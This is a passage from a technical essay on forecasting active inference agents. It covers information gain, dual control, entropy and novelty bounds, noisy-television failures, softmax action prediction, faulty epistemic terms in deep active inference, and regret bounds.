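$$R(x)=1+x^2$$

The agent estimates that it is at 0, and it can stay there or move to 2. Either way, the variance of its estimate before the observation is 2. If it stays, the noise variance is 1 and the expected information gain is ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats. If it moves, the noise variance is 5 and the expected gain is ½ ln(7/5), or 0.17 nats. With λ at 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.38 nats of pragmatic value to stay where the noise is lower. If the noise were the same at both positions, it would give up none.

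These numbers depend on an approximation. When noise varies by state, the exact updated belief is no longer a bell curve, so Corva treats it as one and evaluates the noise at the predicted mean. The paper also allows the agent to average the noise over its whole belief. Under that rule, staying is worth 0.26 nats and moving is worth 0.13. Staying is still more informative, but the agent will now accept a loss of only 0.13 nats to stay, about a third as much as before. Someone forecasting the agent's behavior therefore has to know which rule the program uses.

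Corva proves that the agent's uncertainty after an observation depends on its plan whenever three conditions hold: the noise is always positive and varies continuously with the state, no sensor channel duplicates others, and the agent's actions can move its estimate between places where the noise differs. Under these conditions, no Kalman filter with noise levels fixed in advance can reproduce the agent's beliefs, and if the sensor returns a single number, some plans are more informative than others.

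With two or more channels, this last step can fail. Suppose the first channel has a noise variance of 1 and the second a variance of 2 in place A, and the reverse in place B. In Corva's example both places are worth 0.55 nats, so the information term can't favour either. Yet the agent learns mostly about one thing in A and mostly about another in B. Such exact ties are rare, but they show that the term measures how much the agent learns, regardless of what it learns about.

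Even when the term varies, it may be too small to change the choice. Corva simulated a continuous version of the T-maze with two agents that differed only in their model of the cue. One modelled the cue as becoming clear close up, and the other modelled it as having constant noise. Both set off towards the same arm, because both initially believed the reward was there and the cue was on the way. The first agent read the cue, learned that the reward was in the opposite arm and crossed the maze. The other agent stayed where it was.

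When Corva moved the cue away from that path, the information term favoured going to the cue by 1.72 nats, while the preference term favoured staying away by 4.49. The agent looked only one step ahead, and its first move was away from the cue. If these two figures belong to the same comparison, λ would have to be above about 2.6 for the agent to visit the cue. An agent that planned further ahead might value the cue more, since it could count the reward that the information would later bring, but Corva leaves this to future work.

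Another way to make an agent of this general kind seek information is to change its objective and leave its model alone. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) start with the Bethe free energy, an objective that gives no incentive to seek information. They then require each predicted outcome to take one definite value, which builds in the assumption that the agent will make observations in the future. In their simulated T-maze, this agent sought out the cue and could expect a reward in more versions of the maze than an agent using expected free energy. A forecaster therefore needs to know both an agent's model and its objective to judge how curious it will be.

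### Steering and probing

Control engineers studied the same problem decades before active inference existed. Corva traces it to A. A. Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer the process towards a goal and may also have to probe it, disturbing it a little to find out how it behaves. Feldbaum called this *dual control*. The best balance between steering and probing is usually too hard to compute, so engineers asked when they could safely omit the probing.

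Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse said in 1974 that control has a *dual effect* if past actions influence both the state and the controller's uncertainty about it. (Strictly, this is the dual effect of second order, which concerns the covariance of the controller's errors.) They argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a controller can treat its best estimate as the truth exactly when there is no dual effect. Engineers call being able to treat the estimate this way *certainty equivalence*. It lets them design the part that estimates the state separately from the part that acts.

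The linear-Gaussian agent with constant noise has no dual effect. Its actions never enter the calculation of its covariance, so anyone with its model could calculate its uncertainty at every future step before it moves or observes anything. With state-dependent noise *R(x)*, a forecaster can work out the agent's uncertainty only as the observations come in, even if the agent's actions have no effect. Each observation shifts the agent's estimate, which determines the noise it assumes next, and that noise determines how much its uncertainty falls.

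Corva reports that Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found an error in half of the proof of the 1974 result. They gave a counterexample, a system in which actions influence uncertainty but the best controller can still treat its estimate as the truth. The lack of a dual effect is therefore still a good reason to leave probing out of a forecast, but finding one shows only that probing *might* be worthwhile.

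A forecaster can check for a dual effect before the agent acts by keeping the starting belief fixed, trying each action in the model and seeing whether the predicted uncertainty changes. Corva's software includes a cruder check, which reads a model's description and won't convert the model to an ordinary Kalman filter if the noise depends on a state that other parts of the model can shift. Designers may well need such a check, because many would choose constant noise out of habit or because their software assumes it, and the information term in the resulting agent's code would still return a number at every step.

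### How much there is to learn

A different limit applies when an agent is learning about something fixed, such as which of several maps is correct. Let *H_t* be the entropy of the agent's belief about this unknown after *t* observations. Before each observation, the agent can calculate how much it expects to learn:

$$g_t=H_{t-1}-\mathbb{E}\big[H_t\mid\text{everything seen so far}\big]$$

Now average over everything that could happen and add up the gains for *T* steps. Every entropy between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

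$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big]=H_0-\mathbb{E}[H_T]\;\le\;H_0$$

The inequality holds because a belief over discrete possibilities can't have negative entropy. The agent's total expected information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, no matter how it chooses its actions or how long it runs.

For example, 1,000 equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the agent can take at most 69 steps on average that are each worth 0.1 nats or more. These steps can occur at any point in the run and need not be consecutive. A single run can include more than 69 of them, but because of the limit on the average, the chance of 700 or more is below 10%.

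The sensor from the previous section, which is right nine times in ten, shows that a single run can exceed a limit that holds on average. With λ at 2 and a penalty of 0.25 per look, the agent looks whenever it expects the next look to yield more than 0.125 nats. Its initial uncertainty of 0.69 nats limits the average number of looks to 5.5, and the actual average is 2.4. In a run where the second reading contradicts the first, the expected yields of the first three looks are 0.37, 0.15 and 0.37 nats, which add up to more than 0.69. The total is lower in most runs, so the average over all runs is still only 0.63 nats.

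Those averages use the agent's own prior. If the agent thinks 1,000 worlds are equally likely, the bound of 69 steps applies to the average across all of them. The number could be higher in some worlds if it is low enough in others, so someone who knows which world the agent is in can't assume that 69 steps will be enough.

The truth must also be among the hypotheses that the agent considers. Suppose the agent assumes that its sensor indicates the true hypothesis 90% of the time, but the sensor is broken and alternates between A and B. After the first reading the agent believes A with 90% probability, and after the second it is back at even odds. The expected information gain from each reading therefore alternates between 0.37 and 0.15 nats for as long as the sensor lasts. The bound is still mathematically correct, because the agent's model gives a long alternating sequence almost no probability,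 but it doesn't describe what this agent will do.

### Learning a probability

Many of the fixed unknowns an agent learns about are probabilities, such as the chance that a door is locked. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent can always learn it a little more precisely. The entropy of a belief about a continuous quantity can fall below zero, so the argument above doesn't limit the total information the agent can gain.

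The gains still shrink. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value, the first toss is expected to yield 0.19 nats of information about it. After ten tosses that came out even, the next is expected to yield 0.04, and after a hundred, 0.005. The first hundred tosses together yield about 1.9 nats on average, and each further 2.3 nats requires multiplying the total number of tosses by a hundred. The total information keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, because halving the agent's margin of error takes four times as much data and yields only ln 2 nats.

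Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a version of this for a whole environment. Their agent acts in episodes of *H* steps and knows which of *X* states it is in. In each state it has *A* actions, and it learns where they lead by counting what happens. Its parameter information gain, or novelty, for an action is at most *X*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times it has tried that action in that state at that step of the episode, plus a constant that represents its prior. If at most Γ different states can follow any one action, the total over *K* episodes satisfies

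$$\sum\text{novelty}\;\le\;\Gamma XAH\,(1+\ln K)$$

Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 raises the factor in brackets from 5.6 to 10.2, so the limit on the novelty the agent has found less than doubles.

Unlike the entropy bound, this one holds in every run, because the limit on each visit's novelty depends on how often the agent has made that visit, not on what it saw. A forecaster therefore needs only the counts, which makes this bound much more useful. But these agents' novelty term fades whether or not they have learned the truth. Kandemir and Çelikok show that it fades faster than the agent's errors about which action is best, which can lead to large losses.

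### When the information keeps coming

An agent can know everything about how its world works and still be uncertain about what will happen next. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and always leads to the same room. The right door gives a reward of 0.5 and leads at random to one of eight rooms, which are otherwise the same. The agent knows all of this, and it can tell which room it is in once it gets there.

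The agent doesn't know which room the right door leads to until it goes through. Finding out counts as a state information gain of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, and the agent can gain the same amount in the next episode because the door is just as random as before. With λ at 1, it will choose the right door every time and lose 500 units of reward over 1,000 episodes. It would choose the left door only if λ were below 0.24.

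Kandemir and Çelikok prove in Proposition 5 that this kind of failure can occur. In some environments, an active inference agent loses reward in proportion to the number of episodes, even if it is given the true transition probabilities and rewards. The result requires the reward at stake to be small enough compared with the information available. They describe the failure as an instance of the noisy-television problem, familiar from work on curiosity bonuses.

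The agent's information gain is real. It differs in this respect from the blocked nose, whose unpredictable readings said nothing about the milk. In their analysis, when an agent can see its state exactly, its expected state information gain is the entropy of its predicted next state, which has two parts:

$$H[\text{next state}]=\text{novelty}+\text{average randomness of the transition}$$

Novelty fades as the agent learns the transition probabilities. The other part of the information term settles at the transition's true randomness, which is zero only if the action always leads to the same state. The agent is rewarded for removing uncertainty it created by opening the door, much like the linear-Gaussian agent that chose the largest multiplier.

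The corrected agent that Kandemir and Çelikok propose drops state information gain and keeps only novelty. This loses nothing useful if the agent always knows what state it is in. In the T-maze, though, the mouse can't see where the cheese is, and state information gain is what sends it to the cue. The mouse doesn't have the problem that deleting the term fixes, and without the term it might have to guess between the arms.

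Novelty can also reduce an agent's reward. The agent in Proposition 10 knows its current state, how states follow one another and the reward for each action. It only has to learn how often each state produces each possible observation, which makes no difference to its reward. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that such an agent can prefer a worse action because it leads to many distinct observations. If the environment has *S* distinguishable observations and the agent plays *K* episodes, its losses grow in proportion to *K* as long as *S* is at least 2*K* + 2, which is 202 observations for 100 episodes.

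Suppose the agent can visit a plain room with a reward of 1 or a gallery with a reward of 0.9. Each gallery visit shows it one of 1,000 pictures at random, and it is learning how often each one comes up. The first picture is worth 0.42 nats of information. If the first 100 pictures are all different, the next is still worth 0.39 nats, whereas the next flip of a coin would be worth 0.005 after 100 flips. With λ at 1, the agent keeps choosing the gallery until a picture is worth less than 0.1 nats. This takes nearly 4,000 visits, over which it collects almost 400 units less reward than it would have in the plain room.

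The gallery eventually becomes boring because the agent can learn the pictures' fixed frequencies. But this takes longer when there are more pictures, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. Even if the robot's curiosity is guaranteed to fade eventually, that can take longer than its working life.

Both propositions concern the worst environments that could be found, so neither shows that a typical agent behaves this way. The paper is also a recent preprint. According to its disclosure, AI systems found the counterexamples behind its lower bounds after long exchanges in which the authors made many of the strategic decisions. Readers can check the two examples above with the formulas for entropy and novelty, without relying on those proofs.

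### Changing worlds and growing models

The entropy bound assumed that the unknown stays put. If it can change, every change gives the agent something new to learn. Suppose one of two hypotheses is true and there is a 1% chance at each step that the other becomes true instead. Each step then adds at most 0.056 nats of new uncertainty, the entropy of a 1% chance, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big]\;\le\;H_0+0.056\,(T-1)$$

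This grows in proportion to time, so the total no longer has a limit, but the rate still does. In the long run, at most 56% of steps can be worth 0.1 nats or more, or at most 8% if the chance of a change falls to 0.1% per step. So a forecaster who knows how fast the world changes can say how often the agent is likely to go back and check, even though the checking never ends.

This applies only if the agent's model allows for change. The agents of Kandemir and Çelikok count every transition they have seen and assume that the probabilities behind them are fixed. Suppose such an agent started out treating every probability that a door is open as equally likely, and then found it open a thousand times. If the door is now locked for good, the agent's curiosity barely responds. The novelty of another attempt rises only from about 0.0004 to 0.0005 nats over the first ten or so attempts, then falls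 again as the count grows. Designers sometimes avoid this by making old observations count for less. An agent whose memory of a fair coin fades by 1% at each toss never has the equivalent of more than about 100 tosses behind it. It can notice if the coin changes, but it never completely loses interest, because each toss still offers about 0.005 nats of novelty.

An agent can also run out of hypotheses and invent new ones. Suppose it is practically certain of one explanation, so its entropy is near zero. It then thinks of 1,000 alternatives and divides a 10% probability equally among them. Its entropy jumps to 1.02 nats, enough for another ten steps that each gain 0.1 nats. The entropy bound still applies between expansions. Over the agent's life, the bound is its initial entropy plus the total of all the jumps, which may have no limit if the agent never stops inventing hypotheses.

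An agent's curiosity can fade even if it has infinitely many hypotheses. It could list them all at the start and give the first a probability of one half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The entropy of this belief is only 1.39 nats, so on average the agent can take at most 13 steps that are each worth 0.1 nats or more. We can calculate this limit because the agent has already given some probability to every hypothesis it will ever consider. An agent that adds hypotheses only when they occur to it has no such limit, and nobody could calculate one from its current beliefs.

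## Forecasting the next action

An inside forecast predicts an agent's next action by repeating the calculation the agent is about to make, using the agent's own model, belief, preferences and precision. This doesn't require knowing how long the agent's curiosity will last.

### From scores to probabilities

The agent lists the plans open to it and calculates *G* for each one. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax* function:

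$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

Here γ is the precision. At zero precision every plan is equally likely, and as γ grows the agent becomes *greedy*, always taking the plan with the lowest score. The probability of an action is the total probability of the plans that begin with it. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule in its review of active inference agents built from neural networks.

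In this example, the agent can either look at the sensor that is right nine times in ten or take a rival option that yields no information but has 0.2 nats more pragmatic value. The agent scores actions only one step ahead, with the curiosity weight λ set to 1.

| Agent's belief in A | Worth of a look | Chance of looking, precision 1 | Chance of looking, precision 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 nats | 0.54 | 0.94 |
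| 0.9 | 0.15 nats | 0.49 | 0.30 |

At even odds, looking scores 0.17 nats better than the rival action. With a precision of 16, the agent is therefore about 15 times as likely to look as not to look. Once one reading has raised the belief to 0.9, the rival scores 0.05 nats better and the agent usually takes it. With a precision of 1, the agent chooses almost at random in both cases. Even an observer with a perfect copy of the agent's memory would then predict its first move correctly only 54% of the time.

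The forecast also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose taking the rival ends the episode and the agent considers plans of up to two steps. It can take the rival at once (0.20 nats), look and then take the rival (0.57), or look twice (0.51). With a precision of 1, the chance that it starts by looking is 0.74, up from 0.54. Part of this increase arises because two of the three plans begin with a look, so even an agent that was indifferent among them would look first two times in three.

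### Predicting when the agent will stop

Now suppose the rival is worth 0.1 nats and the agent is greedy, again scoring one step at a time. After two readings that agree, another look is worth only 0.02 nats, so the agent stops. If the two disagree, it takes another pair, and it continues until a pair agrees. Like the agent with λ at 2 in the earlier examples, it looks 2.4 times on average.

An observer can forecast all this before the first look, along with the fact that the agent's final belief will be 98.8% in favour of one hypothesis. The observer can't forecast which hypothesis that will be or how many looks this run will take, because the readings don't exist yet. Once a reading arrives, though, the next action is certain.

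The length of the run so far is little help in predicting when it will end. An agent that has looked ten times without the two readings in any pair agreeing is in the same position as when it started. It is no closer to stopping, and will look another 2.4 times on average.

If the same agent chooses by softmax with a precision of 16, its looks no longer always come in pairs. It stops after a single look in 32% of runs, and sometimes looks again after two readings have agreed. The average number of looks falls to 2.1. The observer can calculate this distribution too, but can no longer predict the next action with certainty from the latest reading.

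### No action is ruled out

A softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Kandemir and Çelikok calculate how low the probability can go for their agent, whose program limits the value of an action to at most *r*₀ for each step left in the episode. No value is below zero, so in an episode of *H* steps the best and worst actions can differ by at most *r*₀*H*. If there are *A* actions and the precision is β, it follows that

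$$P(\text{any action})\;\ge\;\frac{e^{-\beta r_0 H}}{A}$$

With four actions, five steps, and *r*₀ and β both equal to 1, the agent chooses even its worst action with a probability of at least about 1 in 600. Over 1,000 episodes, the chance that it starts at least one with that action is at least 81%. Raising β to 4 lowers the minimum probability to about one in two billion. The minimum may then have no practical importance, but an observer of such an agent can never rule an action out as impossible.

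The floor also reduces the agent's reward. If β is 1 and one opening action is always better than the others by 0.5 units of reward, the agent loses at least 0.8 units over those 1,000 episodes, and it keeps losing at that rate however much it learns.

In this agent, β also sets the weight on curiosity, because one unit of information counts as much as 1/β units of reward. Raising β to make the agent less erratic therefore makes it less curious relative to its reward. In the sensor example, precision multiplied both the information and the rival's value, so raising it made the agent less erratic without changing its relative curiosity.

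A greedy agent has no such floor. Unless actions tie, it takes one action with certainty, so it is the easiest kind of agent to forecast. But a small mistake by the observer also harms the forecast most for this kind of agent.

### Errors in the observer's copy

Most of what the observer needs to know stays fixed during a run, but the agent's belief changes. In the sensor example, an observer who misses the first reading puts the chance of another look at 0.94, when it is actually 0.30.

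Smaller errors matter near a threshold. With the rival at 0.2 nats, looking and not looking are equally good when the agent's belief in A is about 0.85. A greedy agent is certain to look when its belief is 0.84 and certain not to when it is 0.86, so an observer whose copy of the belief is off by two percentage points can be completely confident and wrong. With a precision of 16, the same difference lowers the chance of looking only from 0.55 to 0.47. Randomness in the agent's choices makes the best possible forecast worse but less sensitive to the observer's errors.

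When an agent plans far ahead, an observer may not be able to repeat its calculation. With four actions and seven steps, there are 16,384 fixed plans, which a computer can score easily. But Kandemir and Çelikok's agent uses *sophisticated inference*, a version of active inference in which the agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. If every action can produce ten different observations, the tree of possibilities over seven steps has about 164 billion branches.

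Programs for large problems therefore explore only part of the tree. Champion and colleagues describe an agent by Fountas and colleagues that uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that simulates promising branches more often than others. The agent then chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. It may stop searching early if one action is far enough ahead. To forecast the agent's choice, an observer has to reproduce this unfinished search. If the search uses random samples, a second run from the same belief can give somewhat different probabilities.

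### When the computed term stops rewarding information

So far the agent's program has calculated epistemic value correctly. In larger models it has to approximate, and the approximation may reward something else.

Champion and colleagues built a series of agents in 2023 to find out which parts of active inference work with neural networks. The agents saw images of a simple shape and could move it up, down, left or right. They earned a reward for moving it across the bottom of the image near the correct corner. An agent that failed to cross within 50 moves received a reward of −1. One neural network inferred a hidden state from each image, another predicted the next state, and a third, the *critic*, scored the actions.

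Champion and colleagues tried five scoring rules, four with some version of the information term and one with reward alone, and combined each with three ways of choosing actions. Only the agent with reward alone solved the task, and only when it took its best-scoring action all or most of the time. It failed with softmax choice. They suggest that its scores may have been so close together that its actions were almost random.

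The agent with the researchers' main version of expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. Its information term was the divergence between the state it predicted and the state it inferred from the next image, and it tried to make this divergence *small*. By repeating one action, it became very good at predicting the result. "Down" earned zero on average, while repeating any other action led to the penalty. In another test, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps, then added the term at 1% of its usual strength. The agents' rewards fell sharply.

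In the sensor example, a term meant to reward information can penalise it. The formula for *G* averages the difference ln *Q(s | π)* − ln *Q(s | o, π)* over states and observations together. For a first look this gives −0.37, which lowers *G* and so favours looking. The divergence in the 2023 agent instead keeps the observation fixed and draws the state from the earlier forecast. The same expression then gives +0.51, which raises *G* and so penalises looking.

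Reversing the sign might not have been enough. Another version subtracted the uncertainty of the predicted state from that of the inferred state, which has the right sign, but agents using it also failed. In one set-up, the calculation broke down numerically.

Champion and colleagues also found a fault that occurs without neural networks. They stored small probability distributions in tables and calculated epistemic value while changing the prior belief about the state. The result fell as the updated belief moved further from the forecast, when it should have risen. This can happen if the program calculates the updated belief from a prior that differs from the agent's forecast. Suppose two readings have raised the agent's belief in A to 98.8%, but the program calculates the effect of a third reading as if that belief were still 50%. The third reading is worth 0.02 nats, but the program calculates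 −0.26, so the agent would give up some reward to avoid taking it.

They concluded that how to formulate epistemic value in these agents was still an open question. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, October 2026) deals with a related fault in the term for learning parameters. Many programs use a *mean-field* approximation, which keeps the belief about parameters separate from the belief about states and observations, because this makes the learning rules simple. When such a program simulates a future observation, its simulated belief about the parameters can't change, so parameter information gain is exactly zero for every plan. The agent still learns from real observations, but it can't take this learning into account when it plans. An observer who relied on the written objective would therefore forecast exploration that the program can't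 produce.

Waldeck's repair gives each future step its own copy of the agent's current belief about the parameters and calculates how one more observation would change that copy. The copies don't affect one another, so when a plan visits the same place five times, the calculation treats all five visits as equally new. Replanning after each real observation limits this error.

Waldeck tested the repaired planner in a maze with a short route through fog and a longer one where the agent can always tell its location. The agent knew how its moves worked but had to learn what it would observe in each square. Over 100 episodes, the planner reached the goal 95.8 times on average, compared with 81.4 for a similar planner without information terms. A third version kept the penalty for ambiguity but not the reward for learning. It bumped into the wall beside its starting point in all 500 episodes because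 every unvisited square seemed as ambiguous as possible.

In a second maze, where the agent had to learn where its moves led, scoring every plan exactly led to the same choice of route as the repaired approximation. The grids are small, and each learned result comes from three to five random starting points. Waldeck says the advantage depends on the agent being able to survive exploration and on the unknown region being small. Still, comparison with exact scoring is a useful check, and an observer could run it on a small version of any agent before trusting a forecast based on its stated objective.

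In the second maze, the full planner took a safe detour in all 300 episodes. So did a version without the reward for learning where moves lead, because another term in its objective favours moves with uncertain results. The two planners chose the same route for different reasons, so nobody could have told them apart from their behaviour in this maze alone.

### Watching from outside

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can conclude about an agent from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises its expected utility under that model. The observer sees the agent's decisions, what happens next and the resulting utility, and has seen every possible decision at least some of the time. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs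 about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

Under these assumptions, the observer can predict the agent in that same environment by working out which decision is best. Predicting it in a new environment is much harder, as Bellot and colleagues show with a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. The agent has learned exactly how often each treatment works, both overall and in patients with a given blood pressure. Doctors want to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one of two levels.

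Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. In the first, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The agent may have either model, and the better treatment differs between them.

From the data, the observer can calculate only that the agent expects treatment 1 to do between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than treatment 0. To rule out treatment 0, the observer would need

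$$P_1(z,\text{success})+P_0(z,\text{failure})>1$$

where *z* is the blood pressure that the second drug produces, and the subscripts show which treatment the patient received. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who had that blood pressure to begin with. In the example this share was 40%, so no set of results, however one-sided, could have ruled out treatment 0. The share would have to be over half.

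The condition is exact. Whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the data but imply different decisions, so a better analysis of the same data wouldn't help. The observer needs to watch the agent in more environments or make further assumptions about causes, either of which can narrow the range. If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

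Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. They also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a substitute for the measured outcome. If the substitute is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the limit is −0.64.

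None of these agents has an information term. A curious agent would be harder to predict because it might accept a worse outcome to learn something. For an agent that ignores small differences in utility, Bellot and colleagues rule out a decision only if another is better by more than some margin. This relaxation can be adapted to a curious agent by setting the margin to λ times the most that the two decisions could differ in information. With two possible hypotheses and λ at 1, the margin is 0.69. Their utility scale runs from 0 to 1, so few decisions are that much worse than the alternative.

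The grounding assumption is a bigger problem, because an agent that is still curious about its treatments doesn't yet have correct beliefs about what they do. Its beliefs will change as it learns, so the observer may mispredict it even in the environment where it has been watched. But curiosity also helps, because an agent that tries everything is more likely to give the observer the varied data that the bounds require.

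### Estimating curiosity from choices

An observer who assumes that an agent uses active inference can try to estimate the agent's parameters. Researchers in computational psychiatry do something similar with people when they build a model that reproduces the symptoms of a disorder and ask which of the model's parameters explain those symptoms. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) describe this practice, called *computational phenotyping*, and propose extending it to AI. They note that the practice assumes the model is a biologically plausible account of what produces the behaviour.

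The sensor example shows what such a fit can recover. Under softmax choice, the log-odds of looking are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{look})}{P(\text{rival})}=\gamma\,(\lambda I-v)$$

where *I* is the information from a look and *v* is the rival's value. With a precision of 16, these log-odds fall from 2.69 at even odds to −0.86 at a belief of 0.9, while the information falls by 0.22 nats. Dividing one change by the other gives γλ = 16, and it follows that γ*v* = 3.2.

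An experimenter can estimate only these two products from the choices. An agent with half the precision, twice the curiosity weight and a rival worth 0.4 nats would behave identically at every belief. To estimate λ by itself, the experimenter has to fix the scale another way, perhaps by assuming how much a known sum of money is worth to the person. Two studies that fix the scale differently could report different levels of curiosity for people who behave the same way.

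Estimating curiosity from noisy choices also takes a lot of data. Suppose an experimenter records 100 choices at each of the two beliefs. If the true γλ is 16, the standard error of the estimate is about 2, so the person is clearly curious. If γ and λ are both 1, the standard error is about 1.3, which is larger than γλ itself, and the experimenter can't tell this person from one with no curiosity. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 for this person would take about 650 choices at each belief.

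All of this assumes the experimenter knows what the person believed at each choice. An experiment can control what people see, but not what they remember or how much they trust the sensor. A good fit also doesn't establish that the person values information for its own sake. Someone who plans two steps ahead may look because the reading will help them earn more later, and an experimenter using a model that plans only one step ahead would mistake this for curiosity. Experimenters can separate the two by including trials in which the reading arrives too late to be useful.

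### Does an explicit model explain the agent?

Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference agents are unusually easy to explain. An observer can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did by inspecting its beliefs, preferences, predictions and plans, each of which has a defined role in the calculation. They contrast this with neural networks that turn inputs directly into actions. If an active inference agent does something unexpected, they write, the cause is a wrong belief, an unusual preference or an incorrect assumption in its model, because the agent always chooses actions by minimising expected free energy.

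A small T-maze with three actions and four possible observations illustrates the argument. The agent plans only one step ahead, and the researchers set its beliefs by hand. Going to the cue yields one bit of information and the other actions yield none, so it is easy to see why the agent goes there first.

In this maze, the researchers measure *empowerment*, the amount of control an agent's actions give it over what it observes next. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, rises to 1.58 bits after the agent visits the cue, and falls to zero if the agent enters one of the arms, which it can't leave. These values depend on how the modeller describes the agent's observations. In the standard software version of the maze, which also records the agent's position, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything, so the researchers built a simpler maze. They use empowerment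 to compare degrees of agency, and they don't test whether people can explain or predict what the agent does.

The case for explainability is good for a model this small, because an observer can learn much more from a table of beliefs with labels such as "the cheese is on the left" than from the weights of a neural network. But the explanation is incomplete if the agent chooses by softmax. When an agent with a 0.30 chance of looking does look, the observer can explain why the chance was 0.30, but not why the agent looked this time, because the action was sampled at random.

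The 2023 experiments with neural networks are a harder test of the claim that the decision mechanism is never at fault. The agent that kept choosing "down" had an unusual preference for predictable results that nobody had given it. The preference came from the way its program approximated the information term. The claim therefore holds only for agents that calculate expected free energy correctly, and an observer can't confirm that an agent does so by reading its beliefs and preferences.

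Finding the fault also took a good deal of work, because the agents' hidden states were unlabeled lists of numbers. Champion and colleagues compared the layers of different networks statistically, then passed 5,000 combinations of state and action through the network that predicted the next state. They found that the agent's predictions had low uncertainty for "down" and high uncertainty for every other action. The explicit structure helped, because one layer output the agent's uncertainty and the researchers knew where to look. But a simple count of the agent's actions also showed its habit of choosing "down".

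In these agents, the critic estimates an action's entire score, including effects several steps ahead, as a single number. An observer who sees that "down" has the best score can't tell from this number how much comes from expected reward and how much from the information term. Wilson and colleagues say that explanations are better when each hidden variable stands for one meaningful feature of the world. A designer can arrange this by writing the model by hand, as they did. A network that learns hidden states from images may not have such variables, and an observer would then have to interpret the network before using the agent's beliefs to explain its actions.

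## Bounds on what curiosity costs over time

An observer who can't forecast an agent's individual actions may still be able to put an upper bound on how much reward the agent will lose to curiosity. The usual measure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment and acts optimally. If an agent loses 0.1 units in every episode, its regret is *linear*, growing in proportion to the number of episodes. If regret grows more slowly, for example with the square root of the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Researchers call such an agent "no-regret", although its total losses may keep growing.

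### Nats and rewards

Expected free energy adds information, measured in nats, to preferences that often start out as rewards in another unit. The curiosity weight λ converts between the two units, and the theory doesn't fix its value.

Suppose a delivery robot earns its reward in pounds and λ is 1, so the robot will give up as much as £1 for a nat of information. If its designer records the same payments in pence but leaves λ at 1, the robot will give up at most a penny for a nat. An agent that maximised only reward would behave the same way in both cases.

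### Planning without expecting to learn

Wei's 2024 analysis concerns an agent that already knows how its environment works and only has to infer the hidden state. It treats minimising expected free energy as a decision process over beliefs. The reward for an action is its pragmatic value plus the information expected from the next observation, and the next belief is

$$b'(s')=\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

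This is the usual belief update with the observation left out. The agent uses its observations to update its belief when it acts, but it plans as if it will never learn from anything it sees. Control engineers call this *open-loop* planning.

Without an information term, an open-loop planner assigns no benefit to observing anything, because it leaves out the *value of information*, which is how much an observation is worth because of the better choices it allows. For the cue in the T-maze, this value was about 5.8 nats, and the epistemic term makes up for only 0.69 of them.

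Wei measures regret against the *Bayes-optimal policy*, which makes the best choices possible given the agent's beliefs and takes into account that those beliefs will change. Let *N* be roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, given how quickly it discounts later rewards. For an open-loop planner without the information term, the bound is

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;N\epsilon+(C+1)\,N(N-1)\,R_{\max}\,\bar I$$

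Here ε is how far the planner underrates the Bayes-optimal policy's actions, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest reward. *Ī* is the average information per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. *C* limits how much more often the planner can end up in a given situation than that policy does. Adding epistemic value lowers the bound by (*C* + 1)*NĪ*. If the largest reward is 1, the number multiplying (*C* + 1)*Ī* falls from 90 to 80 (about 11%) when *N* is 10, and from 9,900 to 9,800 (about 1%) when *N* is 100.

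A smaller upper bound on loss doesn't prove that the agent loses less, and these bounds are very loose. The proof assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats, enough to identify one of seven equally likely possibilities. With *N* at 10 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total reward must lie between −10 and 10. No agent can therefore lose more than 20, but under the theorem's assumptions the bound for expected free energy is at least 320. Wei describes the bounds as conservative. The analysis is more useful for explaining what the epistemic term stands in for than for predicting an agent's losses.

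The proof also assumes that seeking information won't distract the agent from its reward. Normally, a more certain belief is worth more because it allows better choices. The information term instead lowers the value of a more certain belief, because an agent that knows more has less left to learn. Wei scales the preferences so that reward outweighs information over the whole run, which means keeping λ small enough.

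Sophisticated inference, in which an agent plans how it would respond to each observation, doesn't need the repair. Such an agent is already Bayes-optimal with λ at zero, if it can complete the calculation. Any information term then pulls it away from the best policy for earning reward. Wei discusses an alternative called *active sensing*, which rewards the agent for being certain instead of for becoming more certain, so the agent gains nothing by making itself uncertain first.

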